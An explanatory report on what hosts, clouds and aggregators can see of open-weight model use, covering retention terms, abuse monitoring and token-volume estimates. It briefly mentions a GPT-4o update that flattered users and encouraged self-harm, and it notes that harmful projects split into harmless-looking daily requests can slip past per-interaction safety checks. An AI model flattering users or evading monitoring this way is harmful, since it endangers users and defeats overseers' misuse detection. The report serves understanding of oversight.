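# What Hosted Inference Endpoints Show, and Miss, About the Use of Open-Weight AI Models

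## How are open-weight models run, and who operates the machines?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, modify it and pass it on. DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and OpenAI have all released models this way. Many people use these models by sending requests over the internet to a company that runs them, while others run the models on their own machines. The company can count the requests and can usually read them, but nobody keeps a comparable record of use on private hardware. Most of what is known about the use of open-weight models therefore comes from hosted services, and how informative it is depends on who operates which machines.

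The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of openness, from models that people can reach only through one application, to models that accept requests from other software, to models with downloadable weights, and finally to releases that include the training data and code. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most models popularly called "open source" are released without their training data, so "open-weight" describes them better. People who have the weights can run a model without its training data.

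### Weights, tokens and endpoints

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The model handles text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and companies that sell inference bill by the token. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) describes the two phases of a request. The machine first processes the whole input together, in a short burst of heavy computation. It then generates the answer one token at a time, reading the weights in use from memory for each token.

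The machine that runs a model must have enough memory to hold the weights, and the largest models need a great deal. It must also hold the text of the request in a form it can compute on. Encryption protects a prompt as it travels across the internet, but the receiving machine ordinarily has to decrypt it before the model can process it, so whoever controls that machine is technically able to read the prompt.

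An endpoint is a network address where software sends requests to a model and receives the output. As long as a developer keeps a model's weights private, every request has to go to an endpoint that the developer runs or has authorised. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what this allows the developer to do: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses these powers over that copy but keeps them over traffic to its own endpoints. It can therefore know a lot about how people use the model through those endpoints while knowing nothing about how they use downloaded copies.

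*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not replace every copy of gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it published the model's weights. It could stop offering the model, but copies already on other people's machines would keep working.

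### Six ways to run a model

The table lists the main arrangements by their distance from the developer. A "host" here is any company that runs a model for others.

| Way of running the model | Who operates the machine | Who is technically able to read prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First-party endpoint | The developer of the model | The developer |
| Partner endpoint | A cloud company or specialist inference company, with or without a contract with the developer | That company; the developer only if the company passes text on |
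| Aggregator, a service that forwards requests to many hosts | Whichever host receives the request | The aggregator and the host |
| Rented machine under the user's control | The user runs the software; a rental company owns or manages the hardware | The user; normally not the rental company |
| An organisation's own servers | The organisation | The organisation's administrators |
| Personal computer | The user | The user |

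The first three rows are hosted use and the last three are self-hosted use. The word "partner" overstates some second-row companies' relationship with the model's publisher, since a host can start serving an open-weight model by downloading the files, subject to the licence. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent of how faithfully hosts serve open models, describes this as moving execution out of the publisher's trusted environment. The ability to monitor use moves to the host as well. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, from a 2024 workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with GitHub, concludes that hosting services that run inference may be able to monitor use much as an application's maker can.

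A host can usually read the text it processes, but there are exceptions. DuckDuckGo, the search company, offers a chat service in which a host named Tinfoil runs gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot look into. Tinfoil therefore has no text to examine, and DuckDuckGo labels these models "zero provider visibility".

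The table also leaves out the application that sends prompts to the model. If a chat program or code editor sends them through its maker's servers, the maker can also read them, whichever row of the table applies. The path can change with the user's settings. *AI Privacy*, from the documentation for the code editor Zed, lists the request paths and who handles the model requests on each.

A model running on an organisation's own servers is self-hosted from the developer's point of view, but the person using it may not operate the machine. Stanford University tells researchers who run models on Sherlock, its computing cluster, that their prompts never leave the university's infrastructure. The model's developer cannot see this use, and the university operates the cluster for the researchers.

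### One request, by two routes

Suppose a programmer asks a code editor why a function fails. The editor builds a prompt from the question, the relevant file and some standing instructions. It sends the prompt to OpenRouter, an aggregator, along with the name of an open-weight model and a key that identifies the account.

OpenRouter's *Provider routing* describes how the service chooses a host for text requests by default. It compares the hosts that offer the model on their actual price, their speed, how often they reject requests or fail, and whether they return well-formed instructions to other software. It then picks one at random, favoring the better ones. If the request fails, the service draws again from the remaining hosts, so one prompt can reach more than one company. The programmer can narrow the choice, for instance by excluding hosts that collect user data.

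OpenRouter handles the full text that passes through it. By default, it stores metadata about each request, such as token counts and response time, but it stores the prompt or the answer only if the customer opts in or an exception applies. It also screens requests in transit for child sexual abuse material and sorts a small sample of prompts by subject, both of which require access to the text.

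The host receives the prompt, converts it into tokens, runs the model and sends the answer back along the same route. It may keep a copy, depending on its terms. The model's developer isn't involved unless the request happened to go to the developer's own endpoint.

A log entry that credits a request to a given model relies on the host's report of which model it ran, so even the model's name is not certain. Hosts often serve quantized versions, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Wu and colleagues stress that customers see only the returned text and whatever details the host chooses to report, and cannot tell from these whether the host ran the advertised version, an older one or a cheaper substitute.

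The programmer can also point the same editor at a model on a laptop, using Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. By default, Ollama listens at 127.0.0.1, an address a computer uses to reach itself. The editor sends the same prompt there, Ollama loads the weights into memory and runs the model, and the answer returns to the editor without crossing a network or involving an aggregator or host. The company that makes Ollama says it does not see prompts processed locally, although its *Privacy Policy* allows it to collect limited metadata, such as the program's version and the number of requests.

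Before running the model on the laptop, the programmer had to download the weights, and the site that supplied them could record that download. The record would not show whether the programmer went on to ask the model a single question or use it every day for years.

### Two cases in between

A user who wants to run a large model without buying the hardware can rent a machine with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation), install inference software and load the weights. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of the role computing providers could play in AI regulation, lists what the rental company can observe: which machines it assigned to whom and for how long, how hard the chips are working, and how much power they draw. The company can estimate the amount of computation from the assignment records alone by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the hours rented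 and an assumed rate of use. The study calls these properties "essentially metadata". They don't include prompts, and a week of generating fraudulent emails could produce much the same load as a week of summarising contracts.

The table says "normally not" because whoever physically controls the hardware is kept away from the data partly by contract. Runpod, a GPU rental company that also lists machines owned by third parties, says its terms forbid those owners from trying to access client data, which implies that such access is possible. For sensitive work, it recommends machines that the customer shares with nobody.

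In the opposite case, software on a personal computer sends the work elsewhere. In September 2025, Ollama announced in *Cloud models* (2025) that users could run models too big for a personal computer on the company's servers, with the same commands as before. The names of these models end in "cloud". *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a study of attacks on exposed AI servers, notes that the program can serve as a proxy for models hosted in the cloud. The editor still sends its prompt to the laptop's own address, and the program forwards it. Ollama says that it processes this text to provide the service and does not store it. Users can turn off all cloud features with a setting.

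An installed copy of Ollama is poor evidence of self-hosted use, because a person who reports running models "in Ollama" may self-host the small ones and use a hosted service for the large ones.

### Why the largest models often run on hosts

The main obstacle to self-hosting is memory. A model's weights take up their number times the bytes each occupies, so a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes for its weights alone. *RealFin* (2026), a test of how language models reason about finance, ran each of its 7-billion-weight models on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A 70-billion-weight model took two data-centre GPUs with 96 gigabytes each. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are far larger and also free to download, but the project used the developer's official endpoint for them and so needed no GPUs of its own to run them.

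Quantization reduces the memory a model needs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights but takes up only about 63 gigabytes at roughly four bits per weight, and in the same project it ran on a single data-centre GPU. But the leading open models have grown faster than such savings can offset. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at about 145 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte) and those of its successor, V4.1-Flash, at 475. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the chip maker AMD describes a working installation on eight of its data-centre GPUs. Wu and colleagues report that the official guide for the older Kimi K2 gives 16 GPUs as the smallest unit in one standard configuration.

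The machine also needs memory to store intermediate results for every token it has read or written in the requests in progress. On a server with eight small GPUs, Zheng and colleagues found that loading all of DeepSeek-V4-Flash onto the GPUs left 5.5 gibibytes for these results, enough for 124,000 tokens across all requests. A few people working on long documents at once could use that up.

Most of these models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has more than 800 billion weights and uses 40 billion of them per token, according to Voorhees in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model*. At one byte per weight, the machine must read 40 gigabytes for each token, so if its memory delivers 800 gigabytes a second, it can generate at most 20 tokens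 a second. Using fewer weights per token makes the model faster, but the whole model must still be in memory because the next token may need different weights. Meta designed the model to run on several linked Apple desktop computers, and Bell (2026), in *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs*, says it needs one terabyte of memory.

A user who can tolerate slow output can get by with much less. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, reports on software that runs a 1.5-terabyte model in 25 gigabytes of working memory. It runs slowly because the rest of the weights have to come from slower storage. Zheng and colleagues keep part of the model in a server's ordinary memory and divide the work between its processors and its GPUs, which made generation on average 1.9 to 15.5 times as fast as the best earlier software of this kind. Engineers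 are lowering the hardware barrier, but models are also growing. For now, Zheng and colleagues write, memory demands lead many users to reach open-weight models only through commercial endpoints. Cost also affects the choice between running a model oneself and using an endpoint, because a host can keep expensive machines busy with many customers' requests and a single user rarely can.

### The contrast with a closed model

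The developer of a closed model can also let other companies sell access to it, but the developer sets the conditions, and customers who refuse them do not get the model. *AI Data Privacy*, from DigitalOcean, a cloud company that offers Anthropic's models among others, says that access to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 requires 30 days' retention of prompts and answers for safety reviews. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a different arrangement that OpenAI is trying, in which business customers' data can stay on infrastructure they control while OpenAI receives a narrow signal of possible misuse without the underlying text.

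The developer of an open-weight model can write conditions into a licence, but it cannot revoke access for a host or user who already has the files. The developer of a closed model can monitor the requests that reach its endpoints but, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, may still know little about what people do with the answers.

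## What do developers learn from their own endpoints, cloud partners and aggregators?

A developer that runs its own endpoint receives the prompts, the answers and the customer's account details. If a cloud company serves the model, that company receives this data instead, and the developer usually gets sales figures at most. An aggregator publishes some totals, which the developer can read like anyone else.

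A host can have five kinds of information about the use of the models it serves. It has to handle three of them to serve and bill its customers: account identity (who pays and how to reach them), content (the text of prompts and outputs) and metadata (the time, model and token count of each request). From the metadata, it can work out its own total volume of requests or tokens. It has abuse flags, which are judgments by software or a human reviewer that a request may break the rules, only if it screens the traffic.

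The table shows how much of this reaches the developer of an open-weight model. Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry are cloud services that run models from many developers.

| Where the request goes | Account identity | Prompts and outputs | Metadata | Abuse flags | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own endpoint | Yes | Yes, subject to its retention terms | Yes | Yes, if it screens | Yes |
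| Amazon Bedrock | Not specified | No | AWS may share usage information without content | No stated route | AWS may share it |
| Microsoft Foundry, billed by the token | Microsoft may share contact details | No | Transaction details only | No stated route | Microsoft may share it |
| Host with no contract with the developer | No | No | No | No | No, unless the host volunteers it |
| OpenRouter, sending the request to another company's host | No | No | Only as published totals | No | Public rankings of traffic through OpenRouter |

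### The developer's own endpoint

When someone sends a prompt to DeepSeek's own endpoint, DeepSeek receives the text and can connect it with the account's earlier requests, screen it, and suspend the account. If the person sends the prompt to a DeepSeek model on Bedrock instead, DeepSeek doesn't receive it and can't do any of these things.

One account can cover many people, however. A company with a homework app can send every pupil's question under a single API key. The model developer then sees one customer with heavy traffic, and learns about the pupils only from their questions.

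A developer's own terms determine whether it can go back to the text later. Google and OpenAI, which both publish open-weight models alongside their closed ones, set themselves different limits. Google Cloud says that it screens requests to its ordinary cloud models with automated classifiers and may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days if they find something suspicious. Authorised employees may then read the flagged prompts and contact the customer. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a contract that replaces the standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default. Google may therefore have a better record of misuse by small customers than by those with such contracts.

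OpenAI offers eligible customers zero data retention, under which it commits not to keep prompts or answers after processing a request, so its staff cannot review them later. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, while the existing safety systems compatible with zero retention judge each interaction separately. Someone who asked for one harmless-looking step of a harmful project each day could get past such a system, even though every request went to OpenAI. OpenAI is testing a signal-only system that is meant to close this gap by looking across related interactions. Axios reports that if OpenAI stores the data, the customer can hold the encryption keys.

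An endpoint can be first-party even when a cloud company bills the customer. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, sells and bills for a service called Claude Platform on AWS, alongside Bedrock. Under the service terms that AWS (2026) published in May, customers of Claude Platform on AWS authorise AWS to pass their prompts and the associated metadata to Anthropic, which processes them outside AWS.

### Amazon Bedrock

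AWS runs the models on Bedrock. It keeps each provider's models in a dedicated deployment account that the provider cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. For example, a prompt to a Qwen model travels within AWS's network to a copy of the model that Alibaba, its developer, cannot reach.

AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's models and Google's Gemma models as sold by AWS, and links to the developer's public licence for each model's terms. Anthropic and AI21 Labs, by contrast, sell their own models on Bedrock under their own agreements. A business that uses DeepSeek-R1 on Bedrock deals with AWS, so DeepSeek may never learn about that customer.

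AWS's *Data retention* describes settings that let customers choose how much text AWS may keep. Under the strictest, "none", AWS writes no prompts or answers to durable storage. The "default" setting follows each model's policy, which may let AWS keep text for safety purposes. A third setting, "aws_review", also lets AWS staff read text. If a model supports "none", AWS keeps nothing even when the customer has chosen a more permissive setting. The model's developer does not receive the text under any of these settings.

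Automated abuse detection is separate from retention. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a process that involves AWS, the customer and sometimes the authorities, but not the model's developer. AWS may use software to look for breaches of its own rules or the model provider's. If it finds a possible breach, it may email the customer to ask for an explanation, and a customer who doesn't reply can lose access. AWS also looks for child sexual abuse material in images, and may block the request, store and review the flagged image, and report it to the authorities.

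AWS used to reserve the right to share anonymised abuse metrics with outside developers whose models it hosted, as an August 2024 copy of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* shows. The document describes classifiers that might run on traffic to those models as well as Amazon's own. AWS used the resulting metrics to find violations and recurring behavior. The classifiers label each input or output with a type of harm and a level of confidence, as AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* explains for a different service. A developer could have learned from the metrics, for example, that the classifier had marked three in every 10,000 requests to its model as inciting violence, and tracked that rate from one release to the next without reading any prompts.

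The current Bedrock page no longer contains this permission. AWS kept similar wording for Nova Forge, which concerns its own Nova models, but did not name anyone who would receive the metrics. In its May 2026 service terms, AWS also reserved a broader right to share information about the use of an outside developer's model with that developer, provided the information contains no customer content. Anonymised abuse rates might qualify, but AWS has not said whether it sends them to anyone, and the clause does not require it to send developers anything.

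### Microsoft Foundry

Foundry offers the same open-weight model in more than one way, and the choice affects what the model's publisher learns. A customer can deploy the weights on dedicated virtual machines and manage those machines, which is close to renting a GPU, or pay by the token for a model that Microsoft runs. When Microsoft runs the model, it processes the prompts but does not share them or the outputs with the publisher, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*. If the customer has turned on content filtering, software screens prompts and outputs in real time for certain kinds of harmful content.

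Microsoft may, however, give the publisher the customer's contact information and transaction details, including the volume of use. The stated purpose is to let the publisher contact customers about the model. A developer could therefore learn that a particular insurance company used 40 billion tokens of its model last month without knowing whether the company was summarising claims or writing advertisements. This information is valuable to a sales team, but the developer can learn almost nothing about misuse from it.

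The seller varies here too. Microsoft's *Foundry Models frequently asked questions* gave Meta's and Mistral's pay-as-you-go models as examples of models that the developer offers and prices while Microsoft hosts them. But Microsoft also lists certain Llama 3 and Llama 4 models, which Meta developed, as sold by Azure, Microsoft's own cloud business. The note about contact details and usage volume concerns the hosted service billed by the token, so it gives a publisher no information about customers who run the weights on dedicated machines.

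Microsoft describes its abuse monitoring in most detail for what it calls Azure Direct Models, a group that includes OpenAI's. Algorithms first look for signs of recurring abuse. If they find any, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. AI models review the sample by default, and authorised Microsoft employees step in when necessary. These employees can open only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. OpenAI and the other providers have no access to any of this text.

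Microsoft may find out that a customer is using a model to write fraudulent emails and cut off the customer's access without the developer ever hearing of it. Microsoft could tell the developer informally, but its published rules don't provide for regular reports.

### The 2026 exceptions for closed models

The arrangement on Bedrock changed briefly in June 2026, when AWS began offering two closed Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To use them, customers had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30-day retention and human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) notes that data had stayed within AWS for every earlier model on the service.

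Securosis, a security research firm, objected that AWS had given up the neutrality that regulated businesses were paying for. It also noticed that AWS told customers their data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic said the retained data would stay in the customer's AWS environment. Securosis thought both could be true, if Anthropic's software and approved reviewers read text that physically remained on AWS's storage. A rule about where data is stored therefore doesn't determine who can read it.

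A comparison by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that AWS has since removed the clause about transferring content to Anthropic, in the version of its service terms dated September 1, 2026. AWS now keeps prompts to and answers from Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may review them itself. Anthropic still makes this review a condition of access but does not receive the text. Customers who qualify for a program called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can get zero data retention, currently until the end of 2026.

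In June, AWS gave itself explicit permission to share metadata with Anthropic about requests to Anthropic's models from products such as Claude Code, a programming tool. According to ConductAtlas, this lets Anthropic attribute use to particular products. The permission covers only Anthropic, but if AWS did the same for an open-weight model, the model's developer could tell coding traffic from other traffic without seeing any code.

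Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for a group of closed models it designates "Advanced AI", and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. The group includes Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra and Sol. Customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google Cloud must also let Google share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

No open-weight model appears on Google's "Advanced AI" list. On Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models get closer monitoring than its open-weight ones. AWS keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days but exempts four open-weight models by name: gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and the two gpt-oss-safeguard models.

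Hosts can monitor use of the open-weight models they serve. In May 2026, prompt logging was off by default for partner and open models on Vertex, Google Cloud's AI service. By November, OpenRouter listed open-weight models on Vertex under "Safety Retention", OpenRouter's label for hosts that may keep prompts solely to prevent abuse. Google appears to have tightened its policy between those dates. The retention is for the host's use, and neither description includes sharing the prompts with the models' developers.

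Anthropic could insist on retention because AWS had no other way to offer Fable 5. DeepSeek has less bargaining power, because AWS could refuse a demand for prompts and keep serving DeepSeek-R1 from the files it already has.

### Volume and revenue

Cloud partners share usage volume most readily, and Meta has published some of this information. In 2024 Meta announced that the use of hosted Llama models, measured in tokens, had more than doubled from May to July across its major cloud partners. Engadget's *Meta says Llama's usage grew tremendously* reported that monthly use grew tenfold from January to July at some of the largest partners. To make these statements, Meta must have received at least token totals or growth rates from several hosts.

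The figures are now more than two years old, and they were limited even then. Meta reported growth without a starting level, so a partner that went from one billion tokens a month to ten billion would look the same as one that went from a trillion to ten trillion. "Some of the largest" may also leave out partners where growth was slower. Neither figure shows what people used Llama for.

Meta's licence gave it an unusual position with these hosts. In 2023, the Llama 2 licence required the largest cloud companies to make a business arrangement with Meta before they could resell the model, according to the South China Morning Post's *Meta to charge cloud providers for AI tech*. Meta planned to earn money from the resale. A developer with such a licence can also try to negotiate for usage reports, but only from hosts large enough to need the arrangement.

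A developer can also estimate volume from payments. Suppose it learns that a host sold $1,000 worth of its model's tokens, at 50 cents per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. That would be two billion tokens if all were input and 500 million if all were output, so the true figure lies in between. To narrow the range, the developer needs the split between input and output, or a usage report like Microsoft's. Discounts would make the estimate less certain.

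Some developers claim usage data in their contracts. Cohere, which has published the weights of several of its models, lists "Usage Data" as its own property in the agreement for models sold through cloud marketplaces, and its definition of customers' inputs and outputs excludes that data. AWS and Microsoft divide the data the same way, so the developer can have figures about use while the text stays with the customer and the host.

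### Hosts without a contract

Many hosts of open-weight models have no agreement with the developer beyond the licence. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. A company can therefore download the model and sell access to it without paying DeepSeek, sharing usage data or telling DeepSeek about it.

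The developer can use price lists to find such hosts and see what they charge, and it can become a customer to see how they serve the model. Neither step would reveal the hosts' customer lists, their traffic or any abuse they have found. The MIT licence does not require a host that bans a customer for running a fraud scheme to warn DeepSeek or the other hosts the customer might try next.

The developer also cannot safely assume that these hosts resemble its own endpoint. Hosts compete on price, speed and privacy, and people with confidential work may pick one because it stores no text. A developer that estimated total use by multiplying its own traffic by the number of hosts would be guessing both how large the other hosts are and whether their customers use the model for the same things.

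### What an aggregator adds

Unlike the developer, an aggregator counts requests to many hosts in the same way, whether or not those hosts have contracts with the developer. OpenRouter bases its public model rankings on the metadata it stores, so Moonshot AI and its competitors can see how much traffic the Kimi models attract through OpenRouter, including on hosts that report nothing to Moonshot AI. The rankings cover only requests sent through OpenRouter, so they miss customers who go directly to the same hosts.

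The rankings contain no prompts, but OpenRouter has two separate opt-ins for storing text. One lets customers keep their prompts and answers in a private log for debugging, which OpenRouter says it does not access or use. The other lets OpenRouter use customers' text to improve its product, in return for 1 percent off everything they spend on models. A customer who spends $10,000 a month would save $100, which is unlikely to persuade a law firm or a hospital, and even less likely to persuade a fraudster. Text shared this way therefore probably over-represents customers whose work is neither confidential nor incriminating.

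OpenRouter sorts a sample of prompts by subject, including some from customers who have not opted in. For those customers, it stores the category without any link to the account. The sample can show what share of prompts concerned programming, but not whether one account asked about the same dangerous subject 50 times. Such repetition would be the clearest sign of many kinds of misuse.

When a request passes through an aggregator, the information about it can also be split between two companies. A host paid through OpenRouter normally sees OpenRouter as its customer and receives the prompt without the name of the person who wrote it. OpenRouter knows the account but by default does not keep the text. If customers connect their own accounts with a host, as OpenRouter allows, the host can again link prompts to a customer. Otherwise, an investigator would need records from both companies to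 establish who had asked for what, and even those records might not include the text.

### Zero data retention in practice

"Zero data retention" covers less than the words suggest, and each company defines it differently. OpenRouter sorts hosts into three groups: those that do not routinely store text after processing, those with Safety Retention, and those that keep text for a stated period and may train on it. If OpenRouter cannot establish a host's policy, it assumes that the host retains text and trains on it. The list of retaining hosts therefore includes some whose practices are unknown to outsiders, so counting them all as potential sources of stored prompts would be a mistake.

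Users can block hosts that retain text, either for a single request or for all requests, and OpenRouter publishes each host's policy. By default, individual accounts that ask for zero retention still allow Safety Retention hosts, while enterprise accounts exclude them, so two customers with the same setting switched on may leave different data behind.

Even the strict version has gaps. OpenRouter does not count it as retention when a host keeps repeated parts of prompts in memory to avoid reprocessing them. Zero retention also doesn't cover most optional tools, such as web search, whose operators have their own policies. When an organisation connects a private endpoint, OpenRouter relies on the organisation's statement about its agreement with the host and does not check it. In a planned update dated October 27, 2026, OpenRouter says it will screen even zero-retention traffic for child sexual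 abuse material and may keep what it flags.

Hosts keep metadata even when they don't keep the text of prompts and responses. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, when Google Cloud grants zero retention for OpenAI's main models, it stops storing prompts and responses but still records token counts and response times. Hosts need token counts to bill customers, so strict privacy terms remove text first and volume data last.

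A company might use gpt-oss-120b on Bedrock, with retention set to "none", to draft replies to customer complaints. AWS runs the model and returns the draft, and automated software may check the text on the way. AWS doesn't store the prompt or the draft, and its staff don't read traffic to this model. OpenAI, which developed the model, receives none of the text either, so the only people who read the request work for the company.

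AWS could in principle have built the service differently, so this privacy depends on its design and its promises. The operator has no way to see the text in the sealed hardware that Tinfoil uses for DuckDuckGo. Either way, researchers studying use have no text to examine afterwards.

Microsoft lets approved customers turn off prompt storage and human review, but it may still run automated review on their requests as they come in. If this finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review from then on. Until the customer agrees, Microsoft may know that its software has repeatedly flagged an account but have no stored prompts to check whether the flags were correct.

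## How much open-weight use passes through hosted endpoints?

No known census measures what share of all open-weight use passes through hosts. That share would be the number of tokens that hosts process with open-weight models, divided by the total that includes tokens people and organisations process on machines they control, over the same period. The hosts include developers' own endpoints, the large clouds and specialist companies. Some of them publish their volumes, but nobody collects the self-hosted volumes.

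In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Lambert relies mainly on three specialist hosts, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI. Amazon and Microsoft probably serve a lot of open-weight traffic too, but Lambert has not seen them report it separately.

The answer would also depend on whether use is measured in people or tokens, since self-hosting could account for many users but relatively few tokens. If ten million people each processed 10,000 tokens a day on their own laptops, they would together produce 0.1 trillion tokens a day, about a three-hundredth of what OpenRouter alone now carries.

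### Hosted volumes

OpenRouter carried 210 trillion tokens in the week ended November 22, 2026, or about 30 trillion a day, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. That was about 29 times the weekly total of 7.18 trillion a year earlier. The total includes closed models. Like OpenRouter's rankings, it covers only requests sent through the service.

A single specialist host can handle more traffic than that. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for businesses, reported more than 40 trillion tokens a day in its July 2026 funding announcement, *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR*. Most of this traffic goes to versions of open models that customers have trained further on their own data. These versions depend on someone having released the original weights, but customers rarely publish the resulting weights, so whether the traffic counts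 as open-weight use is partly a matter of definition.

Fireworks said that customised models accounted for over 95 percent of its tokens, while one of its investors said in Index Ventures' *Candid with Index* that the share was about two-thirds. In November, Lambert reported that customised models alone were handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day at Fireworks, more than double the summer figure. The summer figure would then have been roughly 20 trillion, or half of the total Fireworks announced in July. The company and its investor may define a customised model differently, but the estimates vary so much that they are useful only for rough comparisons.

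The largest published totals come from China. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, and other bodies repeated the figure in an October report. The June volume was nearly four times that of December 2025, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). A narrower official count put June usage at 175 trillion tokens a day. 观察者网's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026) compares the two counts, but its only explanation for the gap is that the larger one covers a wider range of industry.

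The broad Chinese count is about 17 times OpenRouter's 30 trillion tokens, and the narrow count is about 6 times. But the Chinese figures are from June and the OpenRouter figure is from November. In mid-June, OpenRouter's ten largest labs together accounted for about 6 trillion tokens a day, according to *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, a forum post that compiled OpenRouter's data. The broad count is more than 80 times that figure.

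The two counts also don't cover the same people. Only OpenRouter's total includes a programmer in Berlin who uses a DeepSeek model through OpenRouter and an American host, and only the Chinese total includes an office worker in Shanghai who uses a chatbot. A request that OpenRouter forwards to a host in China could be in both. The Chinese totals also include closed models, and no published breakdown separates them out. The comparison therefore shows that Chinese use is probably tens of times what OpenRouter carries, but not what share of open-weight use goes through OpenRouter.

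OpenRouter's share of the world's AI tokens in mid-2026 must have been much smaller than the 5 to 10 percent estimated in *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a report from the investment firm Activant Capital. The report puts Fireworks at 25 trillion tokens a day, roughly nine times OpenRouter's volume, which implies just under 3 trillion for OpenRouter. If that were 5 percent of the world total, the total would be about 56 trillion a day, less than a third of China's narrower count alone.

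The published volumes also can't be added together, because the same tokens may appear in OpenRouter's total and in a host's. Fireworks' figure still shows that hosts process at least tens of trillions of tokens a day with open-weight models and their descendants. The hosted share, however, also depends on the volume of self-hosted use, which the hosts' figures don't measure. If the hosted total were 40 trillion tokens a day, the hosted share would be half if self-hosted use were also 40 trillion, but 9 percent if it were 400 trillion.

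### How much goes to the developer's own endpoint

DeepSeek once disclosed how many tokens its own service processed, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures. Over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, the V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, or 776 billion in total, across the website, the app and the endpoint for other software. For 342 billion of the input tokens, the service could reuse results stored from earlier requests. Excluding those tokens lowers the total to 434 billion, so even a precise measure of use depends on what is counted.

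The disclosure is now 21 months old. In the week ended November 22, 2026, one DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017, processed 65 trillion tokens through OpenRouter, or about 9.3 trillion a day. That is about 12 times the total first-party volume DeepSeek disclosed for one day in 2025.

The two figures don't show how use is split between DeepSeek's own hosting and other hosts, because OpenRouter's 9.3 trillion may include both. Calculating the split would require both a current total from DeepSeek and totals for DeepSeek models from the other hosts, including the clouds that don't report use by model.

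### Why services disagree about the open-weight share

Totals such as China's include both open and closed models, so estimating the numerator requires knowing what share of hosted traffic goes to open-weight models. Several companies publish this share for their own customers, and their figures differ widely.

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs an aggregator called AI Gateway and reports monthly on its traffic. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11 percent in April 2026 to 36 percent in July. Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) says that Databricks, which sells data software to businesses, reported a much lower share for July. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with stakes in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, provides a third business estimate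 in *2026* (2026).

| Traffic or estimate | Period | Open-weight share of use | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Mid-June 2026 | About 60% | Ten largest labs, each classed as open or closed |
| Vercel's gateway | June 2026 | 29% | Four open-weight labs against all tokens |
| Vercel's gateway | July 2026 | 36% | Four open-weight labs against all tokens |
| Databricks | July 2026 | 7.3% | Tokens used by businesses |
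| Databricks | November 2026 | 30.9% | Tokens used by businesses |
| Menlo Ventures | 2026 | 19% | Use by businesses |

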